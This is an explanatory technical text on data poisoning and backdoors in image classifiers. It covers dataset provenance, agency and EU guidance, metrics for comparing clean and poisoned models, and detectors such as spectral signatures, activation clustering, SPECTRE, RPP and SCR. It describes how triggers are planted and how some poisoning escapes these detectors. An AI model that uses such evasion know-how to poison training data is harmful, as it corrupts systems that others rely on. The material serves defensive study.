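A verifier can avoid repeating the training if the trainer produces a cryptographic proof that each step followed correctly from the committed data. Such a proof can keep the data secret from the verifier, but proving a step takes far more computation than running it. The proof also only connects the model to a particular dataset. If one of the clinics had poisoned its scans before the hospital sealed them, an honest trainer would produce a poisoned model with a valid proof.

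### What official texts ask for

The NSA's advice comes from a data security sheet that it issued with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the sheet, but following it is voluntary.

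Besides hashes, signatures and custody records, the sheet recommends certification. Dataset publishers should certify, as far as they can, that their data contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when published, and buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal statement that the data are free from known compromised material. But the agencies also write that prescribing precise methods for filtering malicious data at web scale is currently impractical. A publisher who certifies a web-scale dataset is therefore mostly certifying that it looked for problems. Buyers would learn more from evidence such as test results for the publisher's filters, which the agencies would ideally like publishers to supply. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data themselves not to use it until there is a better basis for trust.

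NIST lists defences but does not require any of them. It treats published hashes as a basic check on web downloads and warns that finding poisoned data in a large collection may be very difficult. It also suggests protecting the origin and integrity of datasets after cleaning them. The order matters because protecting a dataset before cleaning it would preserve any poisoned data it contains.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements for training data do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to have suitable procedures covering where their data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy,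 robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures, so developers could comply in different ways.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment postponed the high-risk obligations and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which probably include X-ray classifiers sold as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers anyone who places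 an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

### When an authentic source supplies bad data

All of these records can be accurate even when the data is poisoned. NIST describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Attackers used a popular sharing platform to submit many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family. A complete custody record would have correctly shown that the samples arrived through an ordinary channel.

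LAION-5B's publisher and files were genuine, and no attacker is known, but in 2023 researchers at Stanford found that the dataset contained links to images of child abuse. LAION later removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. An old copy would still have passed a check against its original hashes. To find the links, LAION instead matched its collection against lists of hashes of links and images from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). This method can find only material that somebody has already identified, so it would miss new images made by a poisoner.

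Records of origin rule out tampering by anyone who only had access to the data after it was sealed, including attackers whose examples no detector would notice. When identified clinics have signed the scans, the records also give a buyer a reason to start from a lower probability of poisoning. But someone still needs to inspect the data as well as its records, even for a trusted reference set.

Records also help after an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a working model back to the training examples responsible. A custody record would then let the hospital identify the clinic or radiologist that supplied those examples and re-examine everything else from the same source. Otherwise, the hospital would have little idea where to look for more bad examples.

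When a dataset comes from a few known suppliers, records can also show the most that any one of them could have corrupted. If each of the 20 clinics provided 5% of the X-rays, and the company's own handling was sound, a single dishonest clinic cannot have poisoned more than 5%. That may still be more than enough for a backdoor, but it gives the hospital a basis for choosing a particular corruption budget.

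Such a limit is much harder to set for data from the open web. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many of them. The NSA repeats this advice. The rule would throw out most unusual pictures, and because one person can own a thousand domains, a pair that appears on many websites may still come from a single source.

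## Comparing classifiers trained on clean and manipulated data

To measure how tampering affects a classifier, researchers manipulate a copy of a dataset they believe is clean, train one classifier on each version and compare the two. Records of a dataset's origin can narrow down who could have tampered with it, but they cannot show this effect.

### Four results

Researchers can test each classifier on ordinary inputs and on inputs with a trigger added, so a complete comparison has four results. Let S be the clean training set, M the manipulated copy and T a correctly labelled test set. The set τ(T) holds the examples in T from outside the attacker's target class, with the trigger added and the labels changed to that class. In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, which puts the training set before the arrow and the test set after it, the results are:

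| | Ordinary test inputs | Test inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | Perf(S → T): clean accuracy of the clean model | Perf(S → τ(T)): clean-model baseline |
| Trained on manipulated data | Perf(M → T): clean accuracy of the manipulated model | Perf(M → τ(T)): attack success rate |

Perf(S → T) is the baseline because it measures how well this kind of classifier can learn the task from clean data. If Perf(M → T) is lower, the manipulation has reduced the classifier's performance on ordinary inputs. Perf(M → τ(T)) measures how reliably the trigger produces the attacker's intended answer, and Perf(S → τ(T)) measures how often the trigger produces that answer when the classifier was trained on clean data.

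Label flipping involves no trigger, so only the left-hand column applies to it. For an attack on one chosen input, a single test shows only whether the attack worked, so researchers repeat the test on many inputs, as Nelson and colleagues did with their target emails.

Performance usually means accuracy, but Khaddaj and colleagues use the margin, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin can reveal a trigger that pushes images towards the target class even if none cross the decision boundary, whereas accuracy changes only when a prediction changes.

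Usually only the people who manipulated the data can fill in the whole table. A hospital that suspects its purchased X-rays were manipulated has M but not S, and it doesn't know the trigger. It can measure only Perf(M → T), which a backdoor is designed to leave unchanged.

### Clean accuracy, attack success and the baseline

For a trained model f and a target class t, the two standard measures are:

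clean accuracy = (number of examples in T with f(x) = y) / (number of examples in T)

attack success rate = (number of examples in T with y ≠ t and f(x⁺) = t) / (number of examples in T with y ≠ t)

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and x⁺ is the same input with the trigger added. The attack success rate excludes inputs whose correct label is the target class, because a model that gives them that label is correct even when the trigger is present. The clean-model baseline is the same formula applied to a model trained on S.

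A classifier trained on clean data still assigns some triggered images to the attacker's target class through ordinary error, and this baseline rate depends on the classes involved. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured it for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes while studying a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing only labels. Their clean model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

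Suppose a defence reduces attack success to 6% for both pairs. By this measure, the backdoor is gone for dogs and cats, but the trigger for trucks and deer still works about 60 times as often as it would on a clean model. Someone who saw only the two 6% figures would think the defence had worked equally well on both pairs.

The baseline can also be high because the trigger resembles the target class, as with the tennis ball that fooled Khaddaj and colleagues' unpoisoned classifier. If an experimenter planted a tennis-ball backdoor and reported a 90% success rate without a baseline, readers couldn't tell how much of that was due to the poisoning.

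*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) handles ordinary errors differently, by counting only the inputs that the manipulated model classifies correctly without the trigger. This excludes dogs that the model already misclassified as cats. It doesn't exclude photographs that any model would misclassify once a tennis ball was added, so the baseline is still worth measuring. Two models may also be scored on different images, because they may not classify the same ones correctly.

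Subtracting the baseline from the attack success rate gives a rough figure for what the manipulation added, because relabelling many dogs as cats can make a model worse at telling the two apart even without the trigger. A researcher can check for this by measuring how often the manipulated model classifies untriggered dogs as cats. If it did so for 15% of dogs without the trigger and 95% with it, the trigger would account for 80 percentage points, and general confusion between the classes would account for the other 15.

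Readers comparing papers also need to check what each one calls its measures. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) uses "clean accuracy" only for the clean model's score and calls the manipulated model's score on the same images "test accuracy". It calls the baseline "ASR-Baseline", while Dey and Islam call it the "clean-label floor".

### What has to stay the same

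The comparison is informative only if the two models differ only in their data. They need the same architecture and training recipe, including the number of passes through the data, the size of each adjustment and any random cropping of images. Carefully tuning these settings for only one model spoils the comparison.

When an attacker replaces 5% of the training examples with manipulated ones, the dataset stays the same size but also loses clean examples. Either change could lower the classifier's accuracy. Training a third model on only the untouched 95% separates the two effects. If that model is as accurate as the one trained on the full clean dataset, the manipulated examples caused the drop. Losing clean examples matters most when they come from a rare class.

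Training results also vary by chance, so researchers repeat each run with several random seeds. Dey and Islam's backdoored models averaged 89.47% clean accuracy over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, compared with 92.57% for a clean run. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 3 points, but with so few runs it could explain a gap of 0.3 points.

The test set also adds uncertainty. A model's measured accuracy a on n independent test examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For 90% accuracy on 2,000 examples, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on new inputs could easily be a point higher or lower. Testing both models on the same examples gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, since examples that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

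Every comparison also needs a run on unpoisoned data, both as a baseline and to show how a defence affects a clean classifier. A defence can reduce attack success to zero by ruining the model. For example, if an attack aims to have images labelled "deer", it will always fail against a classifier that labels every image "truck". Even so, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that papers on backdoor defences report attack success far more often than clean accuracy.

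### Label flipping and backdoors side by side

In a small study, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) compared three long-established kinds of classifier trained on clean and manipulated data. They used two datasets of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. Two of the classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), score each class by a weighted sum of pixel values, but use different criteria to choose the weights. The third, a random forest, combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values.

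From each collection they took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They trained every classifier on clean data, then retrained it with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images poisoned. For label flipping, they chose images at random and gave each one a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they chose images from outside class 0, put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner and relabelled them as class 0. They left the test labels alone. The results at 20%, in per cent, were:

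| | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoor planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
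| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100 |

Label flipping lowered clean accuracy, at least for the two linear classifiers, which lost between 5 and 7 points. Much of the loss occurred at low flip rates. With 5% of labels flipped, the SVM had already lost 5.15 points on clothing.

The backdoor attack succeeded at least 96.67% of the time in all 18 combinations of classifier, collection and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy on digits never changed by more than 1.15 points, and in three cases it rose slightly. The largest loss of clean accuracy in any combination was 3.3 points, for the SVM on clothing at the 20% rate. A developer who tested only on ordinary images could have noticed the label flipping but would probably have missed most of the backdoors.

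The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on both collections, and label flipping never reduced its accuracy by more than 0.75 points. But the backdoor trigger also worked best on the random forest, with a 100% success rate on digits at every poisoning rate. Someone who chose a classifier for its accuracy or its resistance to wrong labels would therefore have chosen the one most vulnerable to this backdoor.

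Khan and Abusager tested only random flips, so the forest's stable accuracy is better evidence about careless labelling than about an attacker who picks the most damaging labels to change. They also used a single seed throughout. On clothing, the forest scored 83.85% with 5% of labels flipped, 83.95% with 10% and 84.35% with 20%, and extra wrong labels are unlikely to have improved it. Differences of less than a percentage point in these results are probably noise, but the linear classifiers' losses are too large to be noise.

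Khan and Abusager report macro-F1 as well as accuracy. A class's F1 score combines precision (the share of images the model puts in the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's images that the model finds), and macro-F1 is the average over all classes. Under label flipping, macro-F1 fell by about as much as accuracy, and Khan and Abusager conclude that the damage was spread across the classes. But the classes are about equally common, so the two measures would fall together even if the damage were concentrated in a few classes. If a perfect classifier began to mistake half of one class for another, accuracy would drop by 5 points and macro-F1 by 5.3. A count of errors by class would be better evidence.

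The poisoning rates were high for a backdoor. Even the 5% rate added about 400 triggered images to class 0, which had about 800 genuine ones. The 20% rate tripled the size of the class, and a developer who counted the labels would have noticed the imbalance at either rate. Because attack success was close to its maximum at the lowest rate, the results do not show how few triggered images the attack needed.

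Khan and Abusager do not report a clean-model baseline either. Success rates this high probably make one unnecessary for the random forest, but the linear classifiers are a less clear case, because the experimenters rescaled each pixel according to how much it varies in the training images. A corner pixel that is nearly always black varies very little, so a white one becomes an extreme value after rescaling and might push even a clean linear model towards some class. Running the six clean models on the triggered images would have settled the question in seconds.

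### When the test set comes from the same pool

All of these measures assume that the test labels are correct, which is false if an attacker tampered with the data before the developer split it into training and test sets.

Suppose an attacker finds the 1,000 emails in an archive of 10,000 that mention a certain courier company and reverses their labels. The developer randomly splits the archive into 8,000 emails for training and 2,000 for testing, so about 200 of the test emails have reversed labels. A filter that classified every email correctly would disagree with those 200 labels and score about 90%, while a filter that had also learned to reverse its answer for the courier emails would match every label and score 100%. If the test emails were labelled correctly, the first filter would score 100% and the second about 90%. The developer has only the manipulated labels, however, and would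 choose the second filter.

The error in a measured accuracy has a simple form:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = ρ · (c − h)

Here ρ is the share of test labels that are wrong. Among the examples with wrong labels, c is the share where the model predicts the recorded label, and h is the share where it predicts the correct one. In the courier example, ρ is 0.1. The copying filter has c = 1 and h = 0, so its score is 10 points too high. The truthful filter has c = 0 and h = 1, so its score is 10 points too low.

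Random flips do less harm to a comparison because no model can learn which labels are wrong. With two classes and 10% of test labels flipped at random, filters with true accuracies of 95% and 90% will score about 86% and 82%. Both scores are too low and the gap between them is too small, but the better filter still scores higher.

A small trusted reference set would expose the filter that copied the courier rule. If an expert correctly relabelled 50 randomly chosen test emails, the chance of finding no reversed labels would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A check of this size would have a 95% chance of missing a rule that affected only one email in 1,000.

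An attacker who can reach only the test set cannot change what any classifier learns, but can still influence which one the developer picks. Reversing carefully chosen labels could make a good classifier score worse than a bad one. A developer can prevent this by having trusted people label the test set, hashing it as soon as they finish, and checking the hash before each use.

### Label errors in public test sets

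Accidental labeling errors can distort a comparison in the same way if a model learns them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest datasets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

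The label error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, and averaged at least 3.3%. The rate was 5.83% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose validation set commonly serves as a test set. These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts who reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs judged 16% of the labels wrong, although more than half of those photographs showed objects from two classes, including the labelled one.

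When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors from the ImageNet test set, the overall ranking of 34 models hardly changed. On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. The large network had apparently learned some of the labellers' mistakes. This would affect the choice of model only if wrong labels were more common. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled photographs made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

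The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because the alternative labels that the workers considered came from a ResNet-50, which probably favours networks of the same family. Northcutt and colleagues do not establish why the larger models did worse.

A full revision of ImageNet's validation labels supports the same conclusion. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, accuracy rose by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, but by only 0.05 points for EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels.

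Their figures imply that EVA-02 reproduced many of the labelling mistakes. Of the 48,114 photographs that show at least one valid class, 4,150 were wrongly labelled. EVA-02's answer matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114, and at most 42,570 of those matches were on correctly labelled photographs. It therefore gave the recorded wrong answer on at least 1,370 (33%) of the wrongly labelled photographs, even though it had 1,000 classes to choose from. Some of these photographs must mislead both people and models, such as those of two snake species that only specialists can tell apart. But some of the matches probably come from labelling habits that the training set shares.

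GPT-5.4's gain calls for caution too, because the annotators could see other AI models' predictions while they worked. This may have shifted the new labels towards such models' answers. The new scoring also accepts any of several labels for a photograph with several objects. Even after the correction, EVA-02 scored well above GPT-5.4 overall, at 91.4% against 77.6%.

Careful revisions can disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with a revision from 2020. Excluding photographs the annotators were unsure about, Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the new revision and 15.7% according to the older one. The two revisions agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of photographs. CIFAR-10 is safer for comparing models trained on clean and manipulated data, since only 0.8% of its test labels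 differ from the most common answer among about 50 people.

Wrong labels are much more common among the examples that models get wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 different classifiers all got wrong and found that 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels. Mislabelled photographs were about 12 times as likely as correctly labelled ones to be among those that every classifier got wrong. This affects tests that researchers make harder by keeping only the examples that current models get wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, one such test, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring that part of the test changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could be chance, but moved some of the top ten models by up to two places in the ranking.

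Test examples with flipped labels would tend to look like unusually hard cases that every model fails, so those shared failures are a sensible place to begin checking a test set. The check works only if at least some of the models learned from data without the same flips. In the courier example, a filter trained on the attacker's archive would match every reversed label, so none of those emails would appear among its failures.

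## Methods that search a dataset for tampered examples

A backdoored model usually gives its poisoned training examples the labels the attacker recorded, so looking for examples that every model gets wrong, which can expose bad test labels, reveals little about a backdoor. Researchers instead give every training example a suspicion score and flag those that pass a cut-off. The catch rate is the share of poisoned examples they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples they flag. A looser cut-off raises both, so researchers also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. None of these figures measures how safe a model would be after retraining on the remaining examples.

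Each kind of score depends on an assumption about how tampered examples differ from clean ones. An attack that violates that assumption can go undetected even if it does a lot of damage.

### Labels that disagree with similar examples

If an attacker relabels a picture of a truck as "deer", the picture still looks like a truck. In a good feature space its neighbours are other trucks, most of them correctly labelled, so the false label stands out. A simple test measures disagreement among the k nearest neighbours of example i:

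d(i) = (number of neighbours whose label differs from the label of i) / k

If k is 20 and a picture labelled "deer" has 14 neighbours with another label, its score is 14/20 = 0.7. One rule used by Dey and Islam flags every example that scores above 0.5, which means that most of its neighbours have a different label. The score doesn't show what those other labels are, which would help anyone inspecting the picture. If all 14 neighbours are labelled "truck", they suggest a mislabelled truck, but if they are spread over six classes, they suggest an unusual picture. Deep k-NN, a well-known version of the test, instead flags an example if the most common label among its neighbours differs from its own.

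The test depends on most labels in each neighbourhood being right. An attacker can defeat it by relabelling a whole group of similar pictures, so that each one's neighbours have the same false label. The ranking is also coarse, since 20 neighbours allow only 21 different scores. In one of Dey and Islam's datasets, 396 images tied for the highest score, so someone with time to inspect only 100 of them would have had no basis for choosing which.

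Another test compares each example with a prototype of every class, which is the average position in feature space of the examples with that label:

p(i) = max over c of (f_i · μ_c) − f_i · μ_y

Here f_i is the example's feature list, μ_c is the prototype of class c, and y is the example's recorded label. The feature lists and prototypes are scaled to length 1, and their dot product measures similarity. A picture labelled "deer" with a similarity of 0.8 to the truck prototype and 0.5 to the deer prototype scores 0.3. A picture scores 0 if it is most similar to the prototype of its own class, as about 92% of the images were in Dey and Islam's tests.

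False labels also shift the prototypes. In FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack that Dey and Islam studied, the attacker changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. In one version, 1,209 of the false labels were "deer", so about a fifth of the images labelled "deer" showed something else, and the deer prototype moved towards them. To reduce this effect, Dey and Islam calculate each prototype, drop the 20% of the class furthest from it, and recalculate it.

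Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find errors in public test sets, works with a model's predicted probabilities. The defender splits the data into parts and has a model predict the labels in each part after learning only from the others, so that no model judges a label it has already fitted. Each class then gets its own threshold:

t_j = average of p_j(x) over all examples x labelled j

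p_j(x) is the probability the model gives to class j. The method flags an example labelled i if the probability of some other class j reaches t_j. Suppose pictures labelled "truck" get an average truck probability of 0.7. A picture labelled "deer" with a truck probability of 0.75 is suspect, but one with a truck probability of 0.6 is not, even if "truck" is the model's best guess. The separate thresholds allow for classes on which the model is generally less sure of itself. The theory behind the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the class, as it roughly does with careless labellers. An attacker who picks individual images violates this assumption.

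All three tests depend heavily on which model supplies the features or probabilities. Dey and Islam kept the nearest-neighbour test fixed and changed only the feature space. They used a version of FLIP that makes the model classify images of dogs containing the trigger as cats. With features from a network that had learned from the false labels, AUROC was 0.546, barely better than guessing. With features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, it was 0.967. As a control, they trained the original kind of network on the correct labels, and AUROC rose to 0.995. So the neighbour test was sound, and the weak result came from a network that had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, where their neighbours had the same label.

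### Outliers in feature space

A clean-label attack leaves no false label to find, so defenders also look for examples that the model represents in an unusual way. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed the best-known method, spectral signatures, in 2018. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes the features h_i of all examples with one label. After subtracting their average h̄, the defender finds the direction v along which they vary most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

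s_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

The method assumes that a trigger shifts all poisoned examples the same way, and that this shift accounts for most of the variation in the class.

A one-dimensional case shows when the method works. Suppose nine clean examples sit at 0 and one poisoned example sits at 10. The average is 1, and each example's score is its squared distance from the average, so the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. Now suppose five clean examples sit at 0 and five poisoned ones sit at 10. The average is 5 and all ten examples score 25, so the scores don't show which are poisoned, although the two groups are as far apart as before. In general, if a share ε of the class is poisoned and the gap is g, poisoned examples score (1 − ε)²g² and clean ones score ε²g². When ε is above one half, the clean examples score higher than the poisoned ones.

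Activation clustering, also from 2018, looks for two groups directly. The defender compresses the features of each class to about ten dimensions, then uses the standard k-means algorithm to divide the class's examples into two clusters. The smaller cluster is suspect. Because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender needs a rule for ignoring most splits. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* ignores any split in which the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the class.

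The experiments in that paper used a white square as the trigger on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays. Poisoning 10% of a dataset can mean poisoning far more than 10% of the target class, because all the false labels go to one class. Sorted by that share, the results were:

| Dataset and share poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | AUROC, spectral signatures | Catch rate, activation clustering |
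|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

The paper does not explain why spectral signatures failed in the last row. In the one-dimensional case, AUROC falls almost steadily as the poisoned share grows, and it is close to chance when half the examples are poisoned. The same effect probably explains the failure here, although real features have many dimensions. Clustering probably failed because of the 35% rule, since the method flagged no images in any of the five runs. The backdoor in those runs worked 97.2% of the time. An attacker who can poison more examples may therefore be harder to catch with these methods.

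Spectral signatures can also fail because clean examples vary a lot. Suppose photographs of trucks differ mainly in their backgrounds, with a typical spread of 10 units in that direction, and a trigger shifts poisoned photographs by 5 units in a direction where clean trucks spread by only 1. The direction of greatest variation is the background, so the scores miss the trigger. SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, rescales the features before looking for outliers:

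z_i = Σ^(−1/2)(h_i − μ)

μ and Σ are estimates of the average and the spread of the clean examples, which SPECTRE calculates in a way that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much. After rescaling, backgrounds have a spread of 1 and the trigger's shift is still 5, so it stands out.

SPECTRE uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to flag, but a real defender doesn't know that number. The defender also can't rely on flagging the highest scores in the whole dataset, because SPECTRE scores each class separately, and scores from different classes aren't comparable. When Dey and Islam tried this with 2,728 flags, 2,372 were outside the class that held nearly all the poisoned examples, and 23% of the poisoned examples were caught. Using the same number of flags within that class caught 81%. Since a defender doesn't know which class that is, the practical choice is to flag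 the same fraction of every class, even though this also flags many clean examples.

### Training loss and influence

A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts the recorded label. The usual formula is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Early in training, a truck labelled "deer" tends to have a high loss because the label contradicts what the model has learned about trucks. But a correctly labelled truck photographed from an odd angle also tends to have a high loss, and the mislabelled truck's loss drops once the model has memorised the false label.

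The loss on backdoored examples often falls unusually fast during training, because a fixed pattern that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class such as deer. Anti-backdoor learning, which Yige Li and colleagues published in 2021, starts by collecting the examples with the lowest losses after a few rounds of training. Flipped labels tend to produce high losses instead, so a defender has to check for both high and low losses to catch both kinds of tampering. Anti-backdoor learning assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the class itself. That assumption is doubtful in a clean-label attack, where the poisoned picture shows the target class and the model can also learn its label from ordinary features.

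Confusion training widens the difference between how a model learns clean and tampered examples. The defender continues training while mixing in trusted examples with random wrong labels, which stops the model from learning the ordinary link between a picture and its class. The trigger still predicts the attacker's label, so the defender suspects the examples that the model continues to fit.

Influence measures what a training example does to predictions on other inputs:

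I(i, z) = loss on z without example i in training − loss on z with it

Suppose a spam filter's loss on one genuine email is 2.0, and removing a certain message from its training set would cut the loss to 0.5. The influence of that message is −1.5, so it is harming the filter's treatment of that email. Nelson and colleagues used this idea when they trained a small filter with and without each suspect message. Retraining a large network for each of 50,000 examples is impractical. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed how to estimate the result from a single trained network:

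I(i, z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

n is the number of training examples. ∇L(i) lists how the loss on example i responds to a small change in each parameter, ∇L(z) does the same for the input z, and H describes how those responses themselves change. The estimate assumes that removing one example moves the parameters only slightly, along a smooth and bowl-shaped loss, which is a poor description of many deep networks.

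To use influence, a defender has to choose a test example z. The choice is obvious after a suspicious error but not before an attack, so the method suits investigations better than routine searches. Each poisoned example can also have very little influence when many others have the same effect. If 500 images carry the trigger, deleting one hardly changes the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues instead search for the group of examples that supports the strongest feature in the dataset.

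### Predictions that barely change under noise

Attackers want a trigger to work on every image, so they tend to choose patterns that the model recognises very reliably. *RPP* turns this reliability into a test. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the prediction changes:

score(x) = average over the noisy copies of the largest change in any class's probability

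If a clean photograph of a cat gets a cat probability of 0.9 and three noisy copies get 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the probability changes by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is the average, 0.4. If an image with a trigger gets 0.99 for the target class and its noisy copies get 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96, the score is 0.02. In this test, unlike the earlier ones, a low score is suspicious.

To set the cut-off, the defender calculates the scores of n examples known to be clean. With n = 100 and a chosen error rate α of 5%, the cut-off is the sixth-lowest of those scores. The paper proves a limit on false alarms:

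false-alarm rate ≤ α + 1/(n + 1)

For these values the limit is about 6%. The proof assumes that each clean example under inspection is statistically interchangeable with the 100 trusted ones. In the paper's tests on a mildly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the measured false-alarm rate exceeded 6% for seven of ten attacks and reached 24.7% for one. A likely reason is that the preliminary model was trained on the images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. Networks tend to give steadier predictions on images they were trained on, which would make clean training images look suspicious.

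The paper also claims a guarantee about detection. It gives a minimum trigger size and states that the method is certain to detect any larger trigger:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

‖δ‖ is the size of the change that the trigger makes to the image, σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. p is the probability of the target class when the trigger is present, q is an upper limit on that probability for noisy copies without the trigger, and ζ is an upper limit on the image's score, which the method estimates from the cut-off. However, the printed proof is of the converse of the claim, that an image whose score is at most ζ must have a trigger at least this large. It doesn't rule out large triggers that have high scores and go undetected, so the evidence that RPP finds large triggers is its measured catch rates.

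### Comparison with trusted examples

RPP uses a small trusted set of 100 clean images only to choose a cut-off. Other detectors compare each suspect example directly with trusted ones.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start from the problem that clean examples of one class can differ from each other more than a trigger makes them differ. They train a network on the suspect data and try to rebuild the features of each example as a weighted mix of trusted examples with the same label:

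r_i = h_i − Σ_j α_ij h_j

The h_j are the features of the trusted examples, and the weights α_ij are non-negative and add up to 1. The method chooses the weights separately for each example to make the remainder r_i small. Suppose two trusted trucks are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space. A clean truck at (7, 0) is an exact mix of the two, so its remainder is zero. A poisoned truck at (4, 3) is closest to the mix at (4, 0), so its remainder is (0, 3). Subtracting the average of the trusted trucks, (5, 0), would instead give the clean truck a remainder of (2, 0), which could make it look suspicious too.

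An unusual picture may have a large remainder just because no trusted example resembles it. SCR therefore searches for a shift that many remainders in a class share, and selects the classes where this shift is much larger than in the others. Within a selected class, it scores each example by how far its remainder extends in the shared direction, and flags those that score well above the trusted examples.

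With 30 trusted examples per class, Yang and colleagues caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples in each of 30 tests, which covered twelve attacks and three image collections. Average false-alarm rates were between 0.2% and 2%, and the method flagged nothing in the unpoisoned collections. When they replaced the individual mixes with a class average, the average catch rate fell to 91% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they skipped selecting classes, the false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

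These results depend on conditions that don't always hold. The selection step relies on the attacker targeting a single class, since a class cannot stand out if many others contain the same kind of shift. At 30 examples per class, the defender also needs 6,000 trusted images for Tiny ImageNet, which has only 100,000 training images.

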